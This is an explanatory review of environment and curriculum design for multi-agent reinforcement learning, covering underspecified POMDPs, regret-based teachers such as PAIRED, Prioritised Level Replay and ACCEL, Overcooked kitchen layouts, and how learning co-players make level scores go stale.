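# Designing training environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning

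## Environments, levels and co-players

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, where they may compete, cooperate or do both. The environment is usually a simulation, and its designers decide its layout, its objects and which other agents are present. An agent trained in one fixed environment or with one partner often fails when the environment changes slightly or the partner is replaced. Researchers therefore vary both the environment and the other agents during training, and much of their work is on how to choose these variations.

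### Policies, returns and memorisation

At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a single number. This repeats until the episode ends. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, with later rewards counting for less:

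R_t = r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, from almost nothing near 0 to almost as much as immediate rewards near 1. The value of a policy is its expected return, and training is a search for a policy of high value. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the usual search method, the policy gradient. The policy is a neural network that plays a batch of episodes. A critic predicts the return from each state, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better results than predicted become more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a very common version, also limits how much the policy can change in one round of updates.

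This objective refers only to the training environment. If that environment always starts in the same state and always responds in the same way to the same actions, a policy can earn the highest possible return without using its observations. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) explain in *SMACv2* that some optimal joint policy then depends only on the time step and the agent's identity, so each agent can follow a fixed sequence of actions. They call such a policy open-loop, and one that responds to observations closed-loop. In practice, open-loop agents won a fair share of battles in many scenarios of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular cooperative benchmark.

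In a milder form of memorisation, an agent learns a mapping from the states it met in training to specific actions, as McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cooking game in which the agent may learn to go to the third cell from the left and interact, instead of learning the general skill of cooking onions and delivering them. The routine earns full reward only while the pot stays in the same place. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on one level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on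 others.

### A kitchen with movable parts

Much of the research on cooperation uses Overcooked, a kitchen game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, take the soup out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. A cook has six actions: a step in any of four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front. Carroll and colleagues score a pair by its total reward over 400 time steps.

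Overcooked-AI comes with five layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks share a tight space and easily collide. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do best by passing onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it.

The game's rules also work in kitchens other than these five. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) treats the cooks' starting positions and the positions of the walls, pots, serving spots, onion piles and bowl piles as adjustable parameters. Θ is the set of all possible settings, and each setting θ defines a level, which is one fully specified environment. Moving a pot by one cell creates a different level with the same actions and the same reward for a soup.

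Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchen levels. Some settings give no playable kitchen, for instance when walls enclose the only pot. Jha and colleagues avoid this by placing the essential objects where the cooks can reach them, whereas Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't check whether levels are solvable and leave that to the method that selects them.

An agent cannot train on every possible level, so training needs an environment distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each level. The simplest choice is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of the agent's ability. Training on more levels helps agents do well on new ones, but the number needed can be high. In the single-agent games of *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents needed as many as 10,000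 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. The alternative is a curriculum, a distribution that changes as the agent learns. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) writes it as p_k(ℓ), the probability of level ℓ at training iteration k. Under domain randomisation, p_k is the same for every k.

### The formal models

The standard model of a single agent's task is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of sets of states S, actions A and observations O, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function I, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent may not perceive the whole state, in which case remembering earlier observations can help.

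Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, left part of this description open. Their underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, adds the free parameters Θ and lets them enter the transition function:

T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

Here Δ(S) denotes the set of probability distributions over states. Specifying θ gives an ordinary POMDP, M_θ, in which a policy π has the value V^θ(π). One can therefore view a UPOMDP as a set of POMDPs, as *COvolve* (2026) does. The parameters can describe more than a layout. In a robot simulation that Dennis and colleagues give as an example, they are forces that push the robot and can differ at each time step. In the kitchen, the parameters stay fixed for the whole episode, and Jha and colleagues make the layout part of the starting state.

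Dennis and colleagues also named the task of filling in θ. Unsupervised environment design is the automatic generation or selection of levels according to the current abilities of the agent in training. That agent is the student, and the procedure that supplies its levels is the teacher. Formally the teacher is an environment policy,

Λ: Π → Δ(Θ^T)

a function that takes the student's policy, from the set Π of possible policies, and returns a distribution over sequences of parameter settings, one setting for each of the T steps of an episode. Domain randomisation is the special case in which Λ ignores its input.

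This model has no separate component for a second cook, but the transition function can include the second cook's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues did this when they trained an agent alongside a fixed imitation of a human player and treated the imitation's actions as part of the kitchen's dynamics. This works as long as the second cook's behaviour stays the same. If the second cook also learns, the transition function changes during training, and V^θ(π) is no longer a fixed quantity.

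Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, gave the other agents an explicit place. Their underspecified partially observable stochastic game, or UPOSG, has n agents. The transition function takes the joint action of all of them, together with θ, and each agent i has its own observations and its own reward r^i. The value of agent i's policy becomes

V^θ(π_i, π_-i) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t^i ]

where π_-i stands for the policies of the co-players, meaning every agent except i. With n = 1 there are no co-players and the model reduces to the UPOMDP.

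The difficulty of a kitchen depends on the partner, and a bad partner does more damage in some kitchens than in others. In Cramped Room, either cook can carry out every step of the recipe, as Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2*. A competent agent therefore still delivers soup, only more slowly, when its partner stands still and out of the way. In Forced Coordination, the same partner reduces the return to zero whatever the agent does. With a skilled partner, the pair delivers soup in both kitchens.

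For cooperative games, Ruhdorfer and colleagues use a narrower model, the decentralised underspecified POMDP (Dec-UPOMDP). It keeps the free parameters and the separate observations, but every agent receives the same reward R(s, **a**) when the team takes joint action **a** in state s. The agents therefore have the same return, and V^θ measures the joint policy. In the original Overcooked, each cook observes the full state of the kitchen but has to infer the partner's policy from what the partner does.

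### Competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive games

The UPOSG allows any arrangement of rewards. In a zero-sum game, the strictest kind of competitive game, all players' rewards add up to zero, so one side gains exactly what the other loses, as in chess and Go. In a cooperative or common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. In HarvestPatch, a mixed-motive game used by McKee and colleagues, six players pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Each player does better in the short term by picking greedily, but the group does worse if everyone does so. Team games combine cooperation and competition. In Capture the Flag, for example, two players cooperate against another two.

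How a co-player's mistake affects an agent depends on the type of game. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the zero-sum tree, the agent prepares for the worst and picks a branch that guarantees it at least 3, then gets 7 when the human errs. In the common-payoff tree, the agent picks the branch with the best joint outcome, 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result available. An agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent can therefore only benefit from facing a weaker one, but it has no such protection when it prepares for a perfect partner.

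Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) stress in *Certifying cooperation* that a shared reward gives agents a common goal but does not by itself require them to help each other reach it. The layouts Cramped Room and Forced Coordination have the same reward function, yet only Forced Coordination requires both cooks to work. A designer who varies the layout at random may therefore produce many supposedly cooperative levels that one agent could clear alone.

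### Where co-players come from

The easiest source of co-players is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, this has the advantage that the opponent always matches the agent's skill, though Samvelyan notes that the agent can forget how to beat its earlier versions and cycle through the same strategies. In cooperative games, agents often need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both partners follow it. In Counter Circuit, for example, two cooks can both circulate clockwise or both anticlockwise. Jha and colleagues observe that once self-play has settled on one convention, neither copy gains by trying another on its own, so the agent may never encounter the alternative.

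A population is a stored set of policies from which training draws co-players. It may hold earlier versions of the student or agents from separate runs at different stages of their training. The student learns a best response to the population, meaning a policy that earns the most reward when playing with or against these co-players.

Cross-play tests agents from separate training runs together. The runs usually use the same algorithm and differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial network and the course of exploration. Cross-play is the common measure of zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation, without practice, with a partner never met in training. A pair that scores well in self-play and badly in cross-play may have learnt incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues warn that the agent may instead fail because an unfamiliar partner leads it into states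 it has never seen.

The corresponding measure for levels is the generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's performance on the training levels and on held-out levels. McKee and colleagues use the absolute difference. An agent that performs equally poorly on both sets has no gap, so a small gap does not prove skill.

### The design question

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, set out three training objectives that differ only in what varies. Let p be a distribution over levels and P one over partners. In the notation used above, with E for the average over the draws, the student maximises:

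| What varies in training | Objective for the student's policy π |
|---|---|
| Partners only, level θ fixed | E over π_p ~ P of V^θ(π, π_p) |
| Levels only, with self-play | E over θ ~ p of V^θ(π, π) |
| Levels and partners | E over θ ~ p and π_p ~ P of V^θ(π, π_p) |

Most work on Overcooked has varied the partner while keeping the kitchen fixed. The combined objective varies both, drawing a kitchen and a partner independently from distributions that stay the same while the student trains. A curriculum can instead pair particular kitchens with particular partners and change the pairs over time. The designer must then decide which levels the student should see, with which co-players, and in which order.

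The learner and the curriculum both change during training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* describes them as coupled: the current training distribution determines the experience that updates the learner, and the learner's behaviour is used to set the next distribution. Co-players that are still learning are another source of change.

Designers must also choose what counts as success. The objectives of Zhang and colleagues are averages, which can look good even if the agent fails completely in some rare combination of kitchen and partner. Samvelyan and colleagues instead seek the policy that minimizes the largest regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, over all levels and co-players. This objective covers every combination, but it requires knowing the best possible return in each one, which in practice designers can only estimate.

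## How a curriculum is built for one agent

Multi-agent curricula extend methods first developed for a single student. Each method has a source of levels and a rule for how often the student trains on each level. The methods differ mainly in that rule, which usually relies on a score for each level.

### Random levels and worst-case levels

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as a teacher whose utility is the same constant for every level. It works when random levels contain what the student has to learn, but often they don't. Dennis and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in small grid mazes where the positions of the walls, goal and start could vary. Random placement hardly ever produces corridors, and agents trained on randomly generated mazes failed every trial in two hand-designed mazes with long routes.

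Rare features cause a similar problem. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds a key and a locked door to such mazes. In most random mazes the student can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall, so few levels teach it to unlock doors.

A teacher can instead look for weaknesses by minimising the student's return, but the lowest returns come from levels nobody can solve. In the mazes, this teacher is rewarded for walling in the goal. Dennis and colleagues also tried it on a simulated hopping robot, where the teacher pushed against the robot's joints. They gradually raised the teacher's permitted strength over 300 training iterations. Once the teacher was allowed full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

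Three mazes show how the possible rules differ. Suppose the student earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the trivial maze, the goal is next to the start. The learnable maze has a longer route, which the student completes in 40% of its attempts. In the impossible maze, walls surround the goal.

| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
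| Learnable | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation draws each maze a third of the time, so two thirds of the training is spent on mazes where the student learns nothing. A teacher that minimises return keeps choosing the impossible maze, because the student cannot improve there. A teacher that maximises regret chooses the learnable maze. Once the student succeeds in 90% of its attempts, the regret on that maze is only 0.1, and the teacher can increase regret by moving to a harder maze that is still solvable. The curriculum therefore gets harder without anyone ranking the mazes.

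### What minimising the largest regret guarantees

With π*_θ for the best policy in level θ, regret is

Regret(π, θ) = V^θ(π*_θ) − V^θ(π)

The teacher chooses θ to make this large and the student chooses π to make it small:

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. At equilibrium, the student has a minimax-regret policy, which makes its largest regret over all levels as small as possible.

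Dennis and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, every minimax-regret policy succeeds in every solvable level, meaning every level where success is possible. First, every outcome must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap C between the rewards of the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either class. Second, some policy must succeed in every solvable level. That policy has a regret below C in every level, since it falls short of the best possible reward by at most the spread within a class. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

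Training for the best average return lacks this property. In an example by Dennis and colleagues with five levels, a return of 75 or more counts as success. One policy earns 75 in every level. Five others each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, for an average of 80. Domain randomisation favours one of these five, although each fails in one level. Their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the policy that always succeeds.

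The guarantee holds only if training reaches equilibrium, which the proof does not establish. It also requires the true regret, which is rarely known in practice.

### PAIRED: regret from a second agent

Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training another agent on the same levels. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), has three neural networks: the student, or protagonist; a rival called the antagonist; and a teacher that builds levels. Each round of training goes as follows:

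1. The teacher builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then up to 50 pieces of wall, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it, separately.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher to increase this difference, and updates both agents to play better.

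In the learnable maze above, one success by the antagonist is enough to give the correct estimate, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In the impossible maze both agents score 0, so the estimate is 0 and the teacher gets no reward for building it. But a solvable maze that neither agent solves also yields an estimate of 0, although its true regret is 1, because the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs.

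In these mazes, reaching the goal at step M out of at most T earned a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T, so quicker solutions earned more. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps earns 0.91 and one that needs 200 earns 0.28. If the protagonist fails in both cases, the teacher gains more from the shorter maze. The teacher therefore has an incentive to build the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and to make mazes harder only as the protagonist improves.

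PAIRED was a clear advance in 2020. Its agents solved the two hand-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of trials, against 10% and 0% for agents with a return-minimising teacher. However, the theory requires not only an equilibrium but also that the teacher and the antagonist respond to the protagonist as well as they could if they acted as one player. Without assuming this coordination, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

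Later experiments showed that the learned teacher is fragile. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that PAIRED's teacher exploited small differences between the two drivers in a car-racing game. It settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy ones. Part of the difficulty is that the teacher makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, so it gets little information about which choices mattered. Mead and colleagues add that learned teachers tend to produce too narrow a range of levels. Extra randomness in the teacher's choices helps, but methods that only select among existing levels have generally done better.

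### Prioritised Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, left the building of levels to an ordinary random generator and concentrated on which ones to repeat. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) keeps a record of the levels the student has visited. Before each episode it decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. After the episode it gives the level a score based on how wrong the critic's predictions were. The error at a single step is

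δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

which is positive when things turn out better than the critic predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The score combines these errors over the rest of the episode, takes the absolute value and averages over all T steps:

score = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_(k≥t) (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k |

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. The reasoning is that predictions are accurate where the student always succeeds or always fails, and poor where it has only begun to succeed.

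PLR then ranks the levels by score and replays each with a probability proportional to 1/rank, raised to a power that designers can tune. With three levels and a power of 1, the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 give probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%. Scores go out of date as the student changes, so PLR mixes in a distribution that favours levels it has not replayed for a long time:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) P_score + ρ P_staleness

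On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, this significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games compared with uniform sampling.

PLR had no robustness guarantee at first. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one in 2021 by describing it as a game with two teachers. A curator replays high-regret levels with probability p, and a generator supplies random levels the rest of the time. At equilibrium, the student's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

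2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, p = 0.5 gives a margin of 1, which rules nothing out. At p = 0.95 the margin is 0.1, and at p = 1 it disappears.

This led them to Robust PLR, a version that trains on less data. The student still plays new random levels, but only to score them. Its policy is updated only on levels the curator selects for replay, and levels are scored by estimated regret instead of the size of the critic's errors. In the car-racing game, the robust version made half as many policy updates as the original and still drove significantly better on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits. In mazes, both versions of PLR did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. Jiang and colleagues caution that they did not prove training reaches equilibrium, and that the curator can only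 choose from the levels the generator produces.

### ACCEL: editing levels that are already hard

ACCEL (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) reduces this dependence on luck. It keeps PLR's store of high-regret levels but also makes small random changes to them, such as adding a wall, and scores the results. An edited level that the student still struggles with can enter the store and be edited further. Complex levels can thus develop over many small edits, even if a random generator would almost never produce them in one step.

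Mead and colleagues point out that ACCEL's edits are still random, so it reuses good levels without learning which changes make a level harder. In their mazes with a key and a door, they compared ACCEL with a learned teacher that builds the maze while the student explores. The teacher fills in each part just before the student sees it, so it receives its reward in many small portions and doesn't build areas the student never sees. When they enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 cells to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, this teacher did substantially better than both PLR and ACCEL. It also took about four times as long to train, which is hard to justify for small mazes where simpler methods do as well.

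### Estimating regret without the best policy

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the student's own experience. (With co-players in the level, the best possible return also depends on how they behave.) Jiang and colleagues used two estimators. Positive value loss is PLR's original score with the negative terms set to zero instead of made positive, so it counts only the moments at which the student did better than the critic predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the highest return the student has ever earned in the level, R_max, with the critic's predictions:

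MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) )

MaxMC and positive value loss can both miss the levels that matter most. If the student has never solved a solvable maze, R_max is 0 and the critic predicts a return close to 0, so MaxMC is also close to 0. The true regret is 1, but MaxMC can't distinguish the maze from an impossible one. Positive value loss can miss very hard levels because the student seldom does better on them than expected. According to Mead and colleagues, both estimators in practice favour levels that the student already solves most of the time.

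Their own estimator, maximised negative advantage, looks for moments when the student reached a promising position and then wasted it. If the environment is deterministic and the critic is accurate, the best policy can earn at least as much as the most promising point in the episode promised:

Regret ≥ max over t of [discounted rewards before t + γ^t V(s_t)] − V(s_0)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 at the start of a key maze and 0.7 after the student picks up the key, but the student never finds the door. Ignoring discounting, the regret is at least 0.5, even though the student received no reward. The full estimator averages such differences over the episode.

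In the key mazes, PLR performed extremely poorly with positive value loss or MaxMC, and far better with this estimator. However, an overestimate by the critic would give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but also solvable ones until the student first solves them by chance.

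### Sampling for learnability

Sampling for learnability, which Rutherford and colleagues proposed in 2024, selects levels by their learnability instead of estimating regret. It draws a large batch of random levels, lets the student attempt each one several times and trains on those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate in the level. The table compares learnability with the true regret, 1 − p, in a solvable level where success earns a reward of 1.

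| Success rate p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Regret | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

Learnability, defined as p(1 − p) for a student with success rate p, is highest on levels the student solves half the time, whereas regret is highest on levels it always fails. When returns are either 0 or 1, learnability equals the variance of the returns, so levels with low variance are too easy or too hard for the student at its current stage.

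Measuring p takes many attempts. A student that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, which would make the level look impossible. The score also depends only on the outcome of each attempt. Mead and colleagues suspect that this is why the method did poorly in the key mazes, where a student may learn to fetch the key long before it first reaches the goal.

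### When training stalls

Even with a perfect measure of regret, a teacher can keep choosing levels from which the student can learn nothing more. For example, two levels might look identical to the student, but the prize is behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other. Opening either door ends the episode. The best policy for each level opens the correct door and earns 1. A student that cannot tell the levels apart does best in the worst case by choosing at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in both. If the regret in every other level is below 0.5, a regret-maximising teacher will keep choosing these two. Researchers call this regret stagnation. Scoring levels by learnability does not solve the problem, because a student that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives both levels the maximum score of 0.25.

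Training can also stall because the student's network becomes worse at learning. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examined PLR on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the student rarely solved and that had low learnability. The student's weights had grown very large, and its critic had become worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the critic makes its predictions improved results with domain randomisation, PLR, ACCEL and sampling for learnability, without changing the rules for choosing levels. In the simplest setting, extending training from two to five billion steps lowered the return of the unmodified student, while the modified student kept improving. The experiments do not isolate the cause of the decline, but they show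 that poor results can have causes other than the curriculum.

### A proof that training converges

The guarantees for PAIRED and robust PLR apply only if training reaches equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to get there, because its student and teacher are both neural networks and theory offers little assurance that such a game will settle. They replaced the teacher's network with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed store. With s(π, θ_i) for the score of level i, the game becomes

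min over π, max over y of Σ_i y_i s(π, θ_i) + α H(y)

H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities in y, which is higher when they are more even, and α > 0 sets its weight. This term keeps the teacher from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring level and ensures that each student policy has exactly one best list y. For the three mazes above, with regrets of 0, 0.6 and 0, setting α to 0.2 gives the learnable maze a probability of about 91% and the other two about 4.5% each. The student and teacher learn at the same time, but the teacher takes much larger steps so that it can keep up with the slowly changing student.

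The convergence proof makes several assumptions:

- The store holds a finite number of levels and does not change during training.
- Episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy varies smoothly with the network's weights and gives every action at least some minimum probability. The teacher does the same for every level.
- The score is regret or the negative of the return, so the teacher gains exactly when the student loses.
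- The student learns by a basic policy-gradient rule, without the refinements of PPO.

Under these conditions, training at some point finds an approximately stationary policy, meaning that small changes to its weights would barely improve its result against the teacher's best response. This need not be the last policy in training or the best one overall. The proof therefore shows convergence only to a weaker solution than the minimax-regret policy that solves every solvable level.

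Monette and colleagues tested a version that departs from most of these assumptions. It uses PPO, usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones, and sometimes scores levels by learnability. In a maze benchmark where they could calculate regret exactly, scoring by regret gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable levels. Their largest gain over earlier methods came in XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks, but only when they scored levels by learnability, which the proof does not cover.

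### Training with few levels

Most of these methods assume that the teacher can try an unlimited number of levels on the student. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) limits the teacher to 50 levels per student. Its teacher, SHED, first tests the student on 10 to 15 fixed evaluation levels. It uses the results to set the parameters of the next training level, then tests the student again after it has trained on that level. The teacher's reward is the total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven.

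Each of these steps takes a lot of computation because the student has to train before the teacher learns anything. Li and colleagues' method, SHED, therefore trains a generative model on the records of earlier students to predict how a level would change a student's results, and adds its predictions to the teacher's training data. In a lunar-landing game, a walking task and mazes, students trained with SHED did better on unseen levels than those trained with domain randomisation, PAIRED or ACCEL under the same limit.

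The limit of 50 levels per student excludes the roughly 2,500 levels used to prepare the teacher. Training a single student therefore takes about 2,550 levels in total, while with 100 students the average falls to about 75. The comparison also gives ACCEL only 1,000 policy updates per student, far fewer than the 30,000 per run in its original experiments. Li and colleagues expect SHED to become less efficient when the teacher has to set many parameters at once. In the mazes, they avoided this by having the teacher choose a few general features, such as size and structure, and leaving the layout to ChatGPT.

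## How co-adapting agents change what an environment teaches

The methods described so far score a level by how the student performs in it. With one agent, only the student's own learning can change that score. If a co-player is learning too, the score can change while the student stays the same.

### Difficulty depends on the pair

Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented game that has four levels and three possible co-players. The table gives the student's regret for each combination of level and co-player.

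| Co-player | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A teacher that chooses the level and the co-player separately picks the one with the highest average regret in each case. It picks level 3 and co-player C, which together give a regret of 0.4. It misses the largest regret in the table, 0.6 for level 1 with co-player A, because level 1 has the lowest average of the levels and A has the lowest of the co-players. Choosing level 3 or co-player C first and then looking for the best match does not help, because every co-player gives 0.4 in level 3 and no level gives more than 0.4 with co-player C.

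If the level and the co-player each added a fixed amount to the regret, the hardest level would be the hardest against every co-player, and the averages would be enough. The regret for level 1 with co-player A would then be 0.30 + 0.325 − 0.33, or about 0.29. The actual regret is more than twice that, and the difference comes from the combination of that level with that co-player.

Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that a level with nothing to hide behind may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while a level full of winding corridors may be hardest against one that defends. They looked for this interaction between level and opponent in LaserTag, where two agents on a grid try to hit each other with a beam of light, and in a two-car racing game. At the end of training, they estimated the student's regret in 16 random levels against each stored co-player. In both games, the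 hardest level on average and the hardest co-player on average did not make the hardest pair. Sixteen levels are a small sample and the regrets are estimates, but the same result appeared in two games that have little else in common.

The ranking of levels also changes as opponents improve. In LaserTag, the teacher at first favoured larger grids, which are harder to navigate. Once more capable opponents joined the population, regret on large mazes fell, and the teacher moved to small grids with many walls, where the two agents meet sooner.

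### Stored scores go out of date

PLR relies on scores from the last time the student played each level. A learning co-player can make these scores wrong even if the student has learnt nothing since. Suppose a student with a fixed policy plays tag against an opponent that is still learning. When PLR scored the levels, the opponent charged straight at the student, but it has since learnt to wait in ambush.

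| Level | Stored score | Replay probability | Regret against the new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 0.6 | 55% | 0.1 |
| Pillars | 0.4 | 27% | 0.3 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 18% | 0.7 |

Because its scores are outdated, PLR now replays levels with an average regret of 0.26. This is worse than drawing levels at random, which would give an average of 0.37. Correct scores would give 0.48.

PLR partly remedies this by giving extra probability to levels it has not played for a long time. Jiang and colleagues make the extra probability proportional to the number of episodes since the level was last played. Suppose that number is 10 for the open field, 30 for the pillars and 60 for the maze, and that this rule has a weight of 0.3. The replay probabilities become 41%, 28% and 31%, and the average regret rises to 0.34, still slightly below random choice. The next visit to the maze will correct its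 score. With three levels this happens quickly, but in LaserTag, Samvelyan and colleagues gave PLR a store of 4,000 levels and replayed a stored level in only half of all episodes. Refreshing every score once would therefore take at least 8,000 episodes, and the opponent keeps learning in the meantime.

PLR cannot correct some scoring errors because it no longer holds the levels. Jiang and colleagues specify that when the store is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score. Just after the opponent changes its style, the maze has the lowest replay probability, so a new level with a score of 0.25 would replace it even though the maze is the hardest level.

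Maximum Monte Carlo has a similar weakness. It estimates regret from the highest return the student has ever earned in a level. Suppose the student once earned 1 against a beginner, but even a perfect player could earn only 0.3 against the current opponent. A perfect student with an accurate critic would still seem to have a regret of 0.7, however often it replayed the level.

Driving simulations show how quickly scores can change in practice. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, applied PLR to recorded traffic scenes in which a single policy drives all the controlled vehicles. They explain that an update which helps some cars also changes their paths, and so creates new conflicts for others. Each update drew on more than half a million interactions, so the policy could change a great deal at once. At the longest interval they tested,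 the rankings of the top 100 scenes had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.25 when success rates determined the scores, and 0.4 to 0.55 with Maximum Monte Carlo. (A correlation of 1 would mean an unchanged order.)

These figures do not separate the two causes of change, because the student and its co-players are the same network. A persistently high score also does not prove that the cars keep creating problems for one another, since *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* found high scores on levels where there was little to learn, even with only one student.

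Koprulu and colleagues responded by spreading replay more evenly over the scenes. In the tag example, taking the square root of each level's weight raises the average regret from 0.26 to 0.31 when scores are outdated, but lowers it from 0.48 to 0.42 when they are correct. The trade-off seems to have been worthwhile. With most of the scoring rules they tried, PLR clearly outperformed domain randomisation, and it reached a 99% success rate about a billion steps sooner.

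### Competitive games can go in circles

As Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, self-play works in competitive games only if an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This is true of transitive games, where every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result of a match is the difference between two ratings:

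φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked by strength, because each beats one move and loses to another. A student that trains against a copy of itself and starts by always playing rock switches to paper, the best response. Once both play paper, the best response is scissors, and then rock again. Each new policy beats the one before. But if a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, each policy averages 0 against the three moves, so the student never gets stronger. It also never reaches the safe policy, which plays each move at random a third of the time.

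Such a cycle can also mislead a teacher. Suppose a level's outcome works like rock-paper-scissors. The student always draws against its copy when the best response would win, so its regret is 1 in every round. On other levels, its regret falls as it improves. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore send the student back to the level where it cycles without improving.

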